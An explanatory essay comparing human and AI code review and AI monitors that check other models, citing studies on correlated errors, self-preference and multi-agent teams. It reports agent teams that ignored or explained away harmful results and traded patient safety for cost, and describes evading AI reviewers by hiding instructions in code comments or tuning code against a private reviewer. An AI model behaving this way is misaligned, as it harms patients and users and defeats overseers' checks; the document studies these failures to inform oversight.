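Second checks are easier to study in software than on a hospital ward, because code-hosting services record who reviewed each change and what they wrote. But an approval without a comment is as hard to interpret as a nurse's signature, since the reviewer may have read every line or none.

### How a pull request works

A programmer who wants to change a program edits a separate copy of its code and then opens a pull request to ask colleagues to accept the edits into the main version. The pull request contains a description of the change and a diff, which shows the lines added and removed. Automated tests run on the new code. A colleague reads the diff, asks questions, requests corrections and eventually approves. Somebody then merges the change into the main version. Many teams set the hosting service to block a merge until at least one person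 other than the author has approved, so the reviewer can veto a change as well as comment on it.

Code review grew out of formal inspections, which Michael Fagan introduced at IBM in 1976. Programmers met in assigned roles and worked through checklists. Fagan reported that in some cases they found up to 80% of errors before testing (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*). Beck writes in *Party of One for Code Review!* that hardly anyone held such inspections because they were too tedious. Later research found that people spotted most defects while preparing alone, not in the meeting. Programmers moved to lighter reviews by email and then, after GitHub launched in 2008, to pull requests.

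### What human reviewers contribute

In 2013, Bacchelli and Bird published a study of code review at Microsoft. According to *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), the study found that finding defects was a main reason for reviewing, but most comments were about style, small improvements and the author's intent. Czerwonka and colleagues, also at Microsoft, later concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. Both studies found that reviews spread knowledge of the code through the team.

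Google's own 2018 study had similar findings. The company had introduced code review mainly so that programmers would write code others could understand, and its developers valued it for teaching as well as for preventing accidents.

Other research links more thorough reviewing to fewer defects after release, but the reviews may not be the cause, since disciplined teams may both review more and write better code. These older studies suggest that human reviewers catch a modest number of defects the author missed, contribute to some joint decisions, and help spread a good deal of knowledge within the team. A machine that finds more bugs than a human reviewer would therefore replace only part, perhaps the smaller part, of what the reviewer contributes.

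### The case for ending mandatory human review

Programmers who use AI agents can now produce code much faster than their colleagues can read it. Latent Space's *How to Kill the Code Review* cites data from more than 10,000 developers showing that teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and spent 91% more time on review.

Monperrus argues that companies should have an independent AI agent review most changes. According to Monperrus, developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on reviews, and code authors often wait more than a day for a reply. An agent answers within minutes, does not get tired and can read the whole project along with the diff. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

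The argument for removing the human approver rests partly on AI being good and partly on the claim that human review of AI-written code has become a formality, because the code looks right, the tests pass and serious scrutiny takes too much effort. *Review is the bottleneck now*, by the software company Rewind, calls a reviewer without the time to trace a change "a rubber stamp wearing the costume of a control". *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) offers some evidence for this claim. It reports that only 16% of pull requests at the AI company Anthropic received a substantive review before the company introduced an AI reviewer, compared with 54% afterwards. For most of the changes made before then, an AI reviewer would have had little human scrutiny to replace.

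Monperrus is less convincing on whether agents already do everything a reviewer does. Much of the evidence comes from SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix reported problems. Noticing problems nobody has reported is a different skill. Monperrus leaves a direct comparison of human and AI reviewers to future research.

The claim about knowledge is also doubtful. An agent can explain any piece of code, but only when somebody asks, while a colleague who has already read the code can help as soon as it fails. Monperrus accepts that informal conversations between colleagues would suffer and recommends pair programming and mentoring to make up for this. Both would use some of the time that ending reviews saves.

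### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The study attributes an increase of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI, but could not determine how much of the rest came from AI.

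The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It dealt with the difference mostly by automating reviews:

| Share of pull requests with | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

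The share of code changes without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes roughly tripled, so the number without human review grew about ninefold. Late in the study, the company also began approving some changes automatically.

He and colleagues looked for damage by counting reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier one. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company and did not rise when a developer started using AI, so a sudden collapse in quality is unlikely.

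Counting reverts misses many kinds of damage. A team reverts a change only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and finds the change easier to undo than to fix. An undiscovered security hole doesn't lead to a revert, and neither does clumsy code that makes every later change a little slower. AI also makes fixes quicker to write, so developers have less reason to revert.

The company's developers did write more bug fixes. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug-fix pull requests per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He et al. cannot tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new ones. They found that developers who had just merged an AI-written change were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. However, they didn't know which files each change touched, so a later fix in the same project could have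 been unrelated.

The number of reverts can grow even when the share of changes reverted stays constant. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times, and customers are affected by the number of bad changes that reach them, not the proportion. Reverts also don't measure whether anyone at the company still understands the code.

Finally, all developers got AI review at about the same time, so no group kept the old system for comparison, and the study cannot isolate the effect of removing the human reviewer. It is still good evidence that a company can double its output and halve the share of changes with written human comments without an obvious disaster within a year.

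Faros AI found less reassuring results in its data on 22,000 developers. As teams moved from low to high AI use, incidents per pull request rose by 243% and merges without any review rose by 31%. Osmani, who reports these numbers, warns that Faros sells products in this market. The figures also do not isolate the effect of review, because the teams were writing more code with AI at the same time.

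Human review is declining in some open-source projects too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. Another person formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and this rate had hardly changed since early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, although this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%.

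### Which defects AI reviewers catch and miss

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) provide much of the comparison Monperrus had asked for. They collected 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects and traced each to the pull request that introduced it. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and developers had found the other half later. The researchers then had AI agents review the same pull requests without telling them about the bugs.

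The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. These figures count only the agent's five most important comments on each change.

| Reviewers | Share of the 1,000 bugs caught |
|---|---:|
| Human reviewers | 50% |
| Best AI agent | 71.9% |
| Both | 82.1% |

The 50% miss rate for human reviewers results from how Yang and colleagues built the test, so it doesn't measure how good human reviewers are. The overlap between the bugs people missed and those the agent missed is more informative. By the joint-miss formula, the error correlation between the human reviewers and the agent is about 0.17, far below the 0.56 between two Danish radiologists. On these bugs, replacing human reviewers with the agent would lower the share missed from 50% to 28%, but dropping the people from a team that already used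 both would raise it from 18% to 28%.

The figure of 18% assumes that people review as carefully when they can see the AI's comments, which may not be true. In an experiment that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who received AI reviews found more minor problems, but they did not find a greater number of serious ones or save time.

AI reviewers are improving quickly. The best result on this test rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between models released in February and July 2026, so the figure may already be out of date. But on the code of two large private projects, performance fell by as much as 25.5%. Bugs there were less often visible in the diff, and finding them required more knowledge of the rest of the project.

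Across the six frontier models whose failures Yang and colleagues analysed, agents opened the right file in 95.6% of reviews but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. They seldom ran the code. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because the pull request's description and a comment in the code both stated what the condition was supposed to do. A human reviewer can make the same mistake, but one who knows the project doesn't have to rely only on the author's description.

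People were better than agents at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding serious bugs and reliability problems. This suggests that code review benefits from using both.

Scores were much lower in another test, *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which used 584 defects taken from reported problems in software projects. The strongest systems found about a third of them, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%. The two tests used different bugs and different systems, so a company cannot assume that a score from either will hold for its own code.

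Human reviewers also raise concerns that have no clear right answer. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) studied changes to the files that tell AI agents how to work on a project. About 25% of human comments were about something missing, compared with 5% of AI comments, while AI reviewers wrote far more about formatting. When three AI products reviewed 446 of these changes, the best reproduced 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns people had raised, and all three together reproduced 6.9%. A second person might not have raised many of the same concerns either, so the low figures partly reflect differences between reviewers. Even so, a team that relied on these products would lose nearly all of those particular comments.

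AI agents can also find real bugs that developers don't consider important. In *PROBE* (2026), agents searched whole projects and found under 1% of the bugs that the maintainers later fixed. Yet a panel of AI judges confirmed 84% of the agents' other findings as real. Deciding which of these to fix requires knowledge of what the software is for and who uses it.

An AI reviewer can find a defect and still wrongly approve the change. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a small Anthropic model set to high effort accepted 28 faulty patches, including 16 whose defect it had named in its review. The model may have considered the missing behaviour unnecessary. A programmer who reads the comments might notice the warning, but a merge rule that checks only for approval would let the patch through.

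*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers in 300 open-source projects adopted 16.6% of suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people. The AI's suggestions may have been less useful, or developers may have found them easier to dismiss than a colleague's. Radiologists in Stockholm were quicker to dismiss cases flagged by an AI than cases flagged by a colleague.

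### One team that made human review optional

The effects on teamwork are harder to measure. One of the few detailed accounts comes from a developer at the software consultancy Atomic Object, whose client team decided in 2026 that an AI tool's approval was enough to merge a change.

Atomic Object's *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review* describes how one team responded to the policy. Some members looked forward to working faster, while others feared that poor code would slip in unchecked. The team agreed on four norms. Everyone would still be notified of every pull request. A person would always review changes to data models and to APIs, the interfaces through which programs communicate, because mistakes there are hard to undo. Programmers could decide whether their other substantial changes needed human review. The team would also improve its automated tests, which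 had gaps and often failed for no good reason.

The same developer reports in Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* that most of these norms lasted only a few weeks. People stopped sharing their pull requests and asking for reviews, even of risky changes. Work on tests remained a low priority. Pressure to deliver was growing, and a team under pressure rarely makes time for optional steps.

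The AI reviewers were good at finding bugs and decent at checking whether the code did what the business wanted when the task was well described. But they approved working code without suggesting better alternatives, such as a simpler design or an existing solution to the same problem, so that part of joint judgement was lost.

Shared knowledge also declined. The team worked mostly remotely, and reviews had been one of the few regular ways to see what colleagues were doing. Without reviews, people found it harder to learn from one another or offer help, which also made them less able to back each other up. Regular calls helped a little, but people soon ran out of things to discuss because they no longer knew each other's work.

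The developer found optional review easier to manage after moving to a smaller team that worked in one place and trusted each other more, because colleagues saw each other's work during the day anyway. The developer did not conclude that human review should always be compulsory.

This is one team's account, written by somebody who enjoyed reviewing and was apprehensive about the change from the start. It includes no count of defects or time saved. Its most useful detail is that nobody decided to stop reviewing the risky changes. A team that wants a person to check those changes can set its code hosting service to require it, so the check doesn't depend on a busy author asking.

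### Intent, risk and responsibility

Osmani is enthusiastic about AI reviewers and thinks nobody can read every line any more, but would still keep people in charge of certain decisions, including whether a change is worth making. A person who writes code has at least thought about why, but an agent's reasoning often disappears when its session ends, and a reviewer may be "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code", as one developer put it. A second AI can check whether the code works, but it rarely detects a requirement that nobody wrote down.

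The first person could supply this understanding before the code exists. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now works alone, ships about 40 pull requests a day and hardly reviews any code. Chen writes detailed plans, lets agents carry them out and has an automated check before each merge. Chen still understands what the code is meant to do, but nobody else has to hear the plan and suggest an alternative. The loss is small for someone working alone but larger for a team that will maintain the same software for years.

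Risk is the other main reason to keep a person. Osmani would give a configuration change a quick look, but would put a change to a payment system through two different AI reviewers, a security check and a review by a person who owns that system. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that their results support merging without people only for narrow changes with minor consequences. For the rest, they want an accountable human to make the final decision.

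Monperrus replies that automated tests already block releases, and nobody demands that a named person answer for every test result. But a failed test only stops a change, whereas an AI approval lets one through. If that change causes harm, its author is the only person who agreed to it. A company can assign responsibility to whoever set up the AI reviewer, but that person has probably never seen the change.

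In an interview with InfoQ (2026), Shevchenko describes a policy that lets the owners of a piece of code merge their own changes with only an AI's approval. This rewards people for taking responsibility for code, and owners are the least likely to misunderstand the code. However, the policy removes the second person where one person already has the most control.

### Separation of duties and the xz backdoor

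Companies also require a second person because the first may be dishonest. Accountants call this separation of duties, and it is a form of required consent. A programmer who can change a payment system alone could divert money, and so could someone who stole that programmer's account.

Several sets of rules apply this principle to software. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law, requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. Auditors usually expect that a programmer who changes an accounting system cannot release the change alone, though the Act does not mention pull requests. According to Randall's *Someone still has to sign it*, security auditors look for, among other things, evidence of approval and testing, and for access settings that prevent the author of a change from releasing it. They do not ask whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

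PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires a review of custom software before release. Version 4 accepts both manual and automated reviews. In a manual review, someone other than the author must check the code, and management must approve the result. An authorised party must also approve each change to a live system.

SLSA, a framework for protecting software against tampering on its way to users, is stricter. Its highest level for source code requires two trusted people to agree to every change.

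The xz backdoor of 2024 shows what such rules are meant to prevent. Xz Utils is a set of free compression tools included in most versions of Linux, and for years a single volunteer maintained it. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful changes. Other accounts, probably belonging to the same operation, complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed the overworked maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan became a second maintainer who could publish releases.

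In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions of the compression software XZ Utils with a hidden backdoor that could have given an attacker control of many Linux servers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in late March after noticing that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. Few servers were running the new versions by then.

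The project officially had two maintainers, but either could publish a release alone. Compulsory review of pull requests would not have been enough, because the attacker had hidden part of the backdoor in files that looked like test data, and the instructions that activated it were in the published package but not in the project's main code. A second person would have had to compare the package with the code and approve the release.

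An AI reviewer might well have noticed that the package and the code did not match. But an attacker can run the same AI reviewer in private and adjust the code until it passes, which is much harder to do with a colleague. Monperrus also notes that an attacker can hide instructions in a comment or a name in the code to get the AI to approve it. No complete defence against this exists. AI approval therefore protects less well against a dishonest author than the AI's success at finding accidental bugs suggests.

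### Whether an AI approval counts

As of late 2026, an AI approval satisfies some of these rules but not others. Under PCI DSS, an AI can do the review, but an authorised party must still approve the release. Under SLSA's strictest level, a human author and an AI approver count as only one trusted person, so the AI's approval does not satisfy the rule.

Sarbanes-Oxley leaves the matter largely to companies and their auditors. So does SOC 2, a type of audit that business customers often demand from software suppliers. It requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes, but does not say how many people must be involved. Practitioners disagree about how to meet this requirement. When the software company PostHog described its AI approver, StampHog, a commenter objected that SOC 2 requires at least two humans. If a pull request contains words from a list covering subjects such as security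 and privacy, StampHog sends it to a person instead of approving it. A company that wants to rely on AI approvals should ask its auditor first. Monperrus expects regulators to accept certificates of AI review eventually, but writes that standards still need updating.

Hosting services have moved faster than the standards. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that an approval from Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, can count towards the number a project requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can turn it on for a whole organisation or a single project and choose which files Copilot may approve. An approval lapses if the author later adds new code. Where the feature is off, Copilot only comments, and the UK Ministry of Justice tells its developers that these comments do not replace its existing approval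 process.

GitLab's proposal *Support request for changes and approvals with Duo Code Review* would let each project choose whether approval from Duo, its AI reviewer, counts. Teams with compliance requirements could still require a human's approval.

If one person asks an AI agent for a code change and then approves the result, the record shows an author and an approver, but only one person has agreed to the change. For the 2025 preview of Copilot's coding agent, GitHub's *Reviewing a pull request created by Copilot* stated that if a project required approvals, someone other than the person who assigned the task had to approve the pull request. GitLab's *Require additional approvals for merge requests with AI-authored commits* describes a request for two human approvals on AI-written changes and one on changes written by people, so that two people would still have agreed to each change.

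Since August 2026, Copilot has been able to automatically review pull requests written by bots, including its own coding agent, according to GitHub (2026). If an organisation also counts Copilot's approvals toward its review requirement, the same product could both write and approve a change, and the coding agent and reviewer may share blind spots.

Even when a person writes the code, the author may have some control over the AI approver. Projects can give Copilot written instructions on what to look for, and GitHub states that Copilot reads them from the version of the code that contains the proposed changes. This lets programmers test new instructions before merging them, but an author could also weaken the instructions in the same pull request that Copilot reviews. Administrators can reduce this risk by leaving the instruction files off the list of files that Copilot may approve, so that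 a person must approve any change to them.

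## AI models that check the work of other AI models

When Copilot reviews code that its own coding agent wrote, AI does both the work and the first check. Organisations can use the same arrangement wherever AI produces more than people can read, such as a chatbot's answers or an AI agent's actions on a computer. One model does the work, another model, called an AI monitor, reads all of it and flags problems, and one person looks at what the monitor flags. A critic is a monitor that also writes out its objections.

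The alternative is for two people to review the working model's output. The two arrangements perform different functions:

| Function | Two people review | An AI monitor flags and one person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Independent detection | Both look for errors in whatever they have time to read | The monitor reads everything, and the person sees only what it flags |
| Watching the colleague | Each may notice that the other is tired or careless | The monitor may notice odd behaviour in the working model, but nobody watches the person |
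| Backup | Either can carry on alone | The monitor shortens the queue but cannot take over the person's decisions |
| Required consent | Two people can both sign and both answer for the result | One person answers for the flagged work, and nobody has agreed to the rest |
| Joint judgement | They can argue about a doubtful case | The person can read a critic's reasons but has no colleague to convince |
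| Shared knowledge | Two people know the work they have read | One person knows the flagged part |

When two people read everything, an error gets through only if both miss it, but when one person reads only the work a monitor flags, an error gets through if either the monitor misses it or the person dismisses the flag. The two people in the first worked example each missed 20% of errors and together missed 7.2%. Suppose a monitor that misses 10% of errors replaces one of them, and the other sees only flagged work and dismisses 20% of the correct flags. The pair then catches 72% of errors (80% of 90%) and misses 28%.

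### The case for AI monitors

Two people rarely have time to read everything that AI produces. If the pair above can read only a tenth of it, chosen at random, they catch 92.8% of the errors in that tenth, or about 9% of all errors. If a mediocre AI monitor flags half of all errors and a person upholds 80% of those correct flags, they catch 40% of all errors. The two people would have to read 43% of the work to match that. They could catch more errors by reading the riskiest tenth instead of a random one, but they would need to know which work is riskiest.

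A monitor also doesn't tire, so the last item of the day gets the same check as the first. And it can greatly reduce how much a person has to review. Suppose 100 of an agent's 100,000 actions are harmful, and the monitor flags 90 of those and 1% of the harmless ones. The person then has about 1,100 flags to review. But only about one flag in twelve is correct, which makes it tempting to dismiss them all quickly.

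Companies can test AI monitors more thoroughly than they can test people. A hospital can plant errors in a simulation to see how many its nurses catch, but it can't take nurses off the ward every week to do this. A company can run a monitor on thousands of planted errors overnight, and again after every update. If the monitor catches all of 3,000 planted errors, its true miss rate for errors of that kind is probably below 0.1%.

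However, planted errors cover only the mistakes someone thought of, and the working model may make others. A good test therefore also includes mistakes the working model has actually made, because a similar monitor is most likely to miss those.

### How often two models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, most with ten options, the study compared 349 models. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

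These percentages matter when a monitor works out its own answer and compares it with the other model's. If both models are wrong in different ways, the disagreement still raises an alarm, but if they give the same wrong answer, the monitor appears to confirm it. The percentages differ from the error correlation in the joint-miss formula, which depends on how often two models are wrong together, whether or not their answers match.

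Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their errors. But buying a model from a different company doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

More accurate models also shared more of their errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models, even between models from different developers and after correcting for the agreement expected from high accuracy alone. Question difficulty did not seem to explain the trend, since models were only slightly more alike on harder questions. Faulty answer keys might explain some of it. When the key is wrong, good models all give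 the correct answer and are marked wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of the errors as models improve. Both studies used models that are now old, so we cannot infer from them how similar current models are.

A newer study measured models and people on the same questions. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, used 3,957 questions, many of them about safety, such as whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. On the 3,163 test questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 33.0% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 35.1%, and a vote among three people 35.4%. The error correlation was 0.60 between the two models and 0.41 between the people and a model. The joint-miss formula then gives the share of questions that both get wrong:

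Sonnet and Gemini: 0.330 × 0.351 + 0.60 × 0.224 ≈ 0.25

Sonnet and people: 0.330 × 0.354 + 0.41 × 0.225 ≈ 0.21

Gemini and the people were almost equally accurate overall, but the people were the better check on Sonnet. They were right on 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, while Gemini was right on 24%. If Gemini's errors had been unrelated to Sonnet's, it would have been right on 65% of those questions.

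Both percentages would probably be different in ordinary use. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that models find hard, and their raters were non-experts from a paid online panel. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. The figures also don't show that two people would do better than two models, because people share errors too, as the Danish radiologists and the paired nurses did.

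### Panels of AI judges

If one monitor shares too many errors with the working model, a company might try adding more. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have produced fewer than one such item. A standard formula converts a panel of *n* judges with average correlation *r* into the number of independent judges that would provide equally strong evidence:

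effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For this panel the result is 2.2 effective votes. At the same correlation, r, adding more judges could not raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found about two effective votes in a panel of 32. The models in that study had to judge how two sentences relate logically, a task on which people also disagree, so some of the shared errors may have been defensible answers.

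Mixing model families makes AI judges more independent, but only partly. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of 21 AI judges, the average correlation between judges was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, the prompt style or the random seed used in training did not eliminate their shared errors.

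The study of 32 judges also found that replacing one or two members could make a panel both more accurate and more independent. The judges removed were among the six most accurate, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. A company that chooses its monitor by overall accuracy may therefore choose badly. It should measure how many of the working model's errors each candidate catches.

### Models that judge their own output

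A monitor may also be too lenient with work that resembles its own. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than equally good output from elsewhere. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), AI monitors rate an action more favourably when they recognise it as their own. The paper also cites research in which models corrected errors from an outside source but left identical errors in their own output.

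AI judges can still favour their own output when they are given a list of specific criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference with a ratio that exceeds 1 when a judge favours itself. On programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for output that the judge recognised as its own. Some self-preference remained when the study compared equally predictable texts, so the explanation suggested by earlier research, that models prefer text they find predictable, doesn't fully explain the bias.

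An AI judge can appear to favour its own answers, or those of related models, without being biased. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model that always prefers its own answers to a weak model's may be right, and that early measurements did not distinguish this from bias. Shared errors can also look like favouritism. A judge that mistakes a wrong answer for a correct one will mark it correct whoever wrote it, and closely related models are the most likely to give that answer.

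Across nine AI judges, Goel and colleagues found that models got higher scores when their mistakes were similar to the judge's, even after correcting for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

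Whether the cause is bias or shared error matters little to a company that wants a monitor, because bad work gets through either way. Using another developer's model is a sensible precaution against both, although the results on panels suggest it will only reduce the problem.

### People who review with an AI critic

An AI critic can also help a person find errors. OpenAI trained models to criticise code written by AI. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reported that evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and that the models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. The models also invented bugs. People working with a critic reported fewer invented bugs than the critic alone, with little or no gain in the number of real bugs caught.

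Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found in *Human-AI Complementarity* that people and an AI fact-checker were more accurate together than either was alone. Both judged whether 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and a majority vote among people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

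The researchers then showed people different parts of the AI's output. Search results and quotations from web pages raised an individual's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not reduce it on the others. Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 84–86% on the sentences it had judged correctly, but people then did significantly worse than unaided people on those it had got wrong, even though the screen warned that the AI could be mistaken. People may stop looking once they see a verdict, but with only quotations, they still have to decide what the evidence proves.

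With the quotations, the combined system reached 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because some of the people who used them had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, people working unaided had improved so much that the combined system reached 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer helped, and showing people verdicts with reasoning and confidence scores made them less accurate.

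The design also misses errors the AI makes with confidence, because people check only the sentences where the AI is unsure. The published percentages imply that the AI made about 110 errors on the 280 sentences that people checked and about 125 on the 1,638 that nobody checked. Even perfect reviewers would therefore have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%.

Two studies of a wider range of tasks had less encouraging results. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that combining people with a small OpenAI model raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestion was right and by a statistically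 insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong, so they mostly adopted good answers and seldom caught bad ones.

Another form of help, in which the model split each question into smaller ones, did not improve the detection of deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the smaller questions covered a conversation's topic but not whether the AI in it was acting deceptively. If so, the model had removed what the person was meant to check before the person saw the questions.

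Shi and colleagues measured how help from an AI model affects people's independence from it. Unaided people were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. People who saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short justification, were right on only 20.6% of them. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, because people with Sonnet's help did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. The correlation between people's errors and Sonnet's, calculated with the joint-miss formula, rose from about 0.39 to 0.62, which made people with Sonnet's help no better a check on Sonnet than Gemini had been.

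The groups were not randomly assigned, so other differences between them may have contributed. A second form of assistance, with Gemini, had a similar effect. Accuracy was also lower with assistance on a task where people had been especially useful. On one set of household tasks, unaided people correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused two that people accepted. On detailed unsafe plans, people's accuracy was 89.7% without Sonnet's suggestions and 81.2% with them.

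Asking people only when the model seems unsure would not have recovered most of these corrections. On the unsafe household tasks, Sonnet often gave the same wrong answer all five times, so its answers gave no sign of doubt. Shi and colleagues suggest showing people evidence without a verdict, or asking for their own judgement before they see any advice. Both would leave people more independent, but they would have to spend time on cases the AI got right.

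### Teams of AI agents

Several AI agents can also divide the work and check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals, because catching that many cases would cost at least about $1,450 per patient. The task tested which goal the agents would sacrifice.

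Teams sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than the single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, on a second task, which was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

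Agents in teams tested the complete program less often. When they noticed a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and it resembles social loafing in people. On the sepsis task, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. The evidence was weaker on the news task. Also, the AI model that labelled these behaviours from the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have made the link look stronger than it was.

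Adding checkers did not reliably help. The researchers tried separate reviewers, programmers who reviewed one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to look at the safety of the whole system. None consistently closed the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety.

Teams did better when one agent, the safety lead, was responsible for making sure the finished system was safe and could change any file to do so. The most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. This arrangement brought teams on the sepsis task back to the level of single agents and did nearly as well on the news task, except with one model.

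A reviewer who can only comment on one part of a project differs from a lead who answers for the whole and has the power to change it. Putting such a lead in charge is a familiar remedy, since people also loaf less when others can identify their contribution. But the study covered only Anthropic's models, and its safety lead was another copy of the model that did the work. Such a lead can make sure somebody runs the test but may still miss the same errors as the rest of the team.

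### Monitors already in use

Most monitors read what a model writes, including its reasoning, but that text may become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that more of a model's reasoning now happens without appearing in the text. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

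Anthropic's interpretability team works on tools that inspect a model's internal activity and translate it into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This admission is more credible because Anthropic has reason to present its own monitors favourably. The tools may still be valuable as an additional check, because they use different evidence from a monitor that reads the output and so may miss different problems.

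Outsiders know little about how well such monitors work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to follow how well AI companies oversee their agents' actions. Anthropic gives a first set of its own figures and plans to let independent evaluators verify its safety practices from inside the company.

### A law that requires two people

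European law will require a second person to check the results of one use of AI, remote biometric identification, in which software tries to establish who somebody is, for example by comparing a face on camera footage with a database. Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover software that only confirms that people are who they claim to be, as at an automatic passport gate.

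The requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum when it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas can lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the value of the rule depends heavily on how often governments use this exception.

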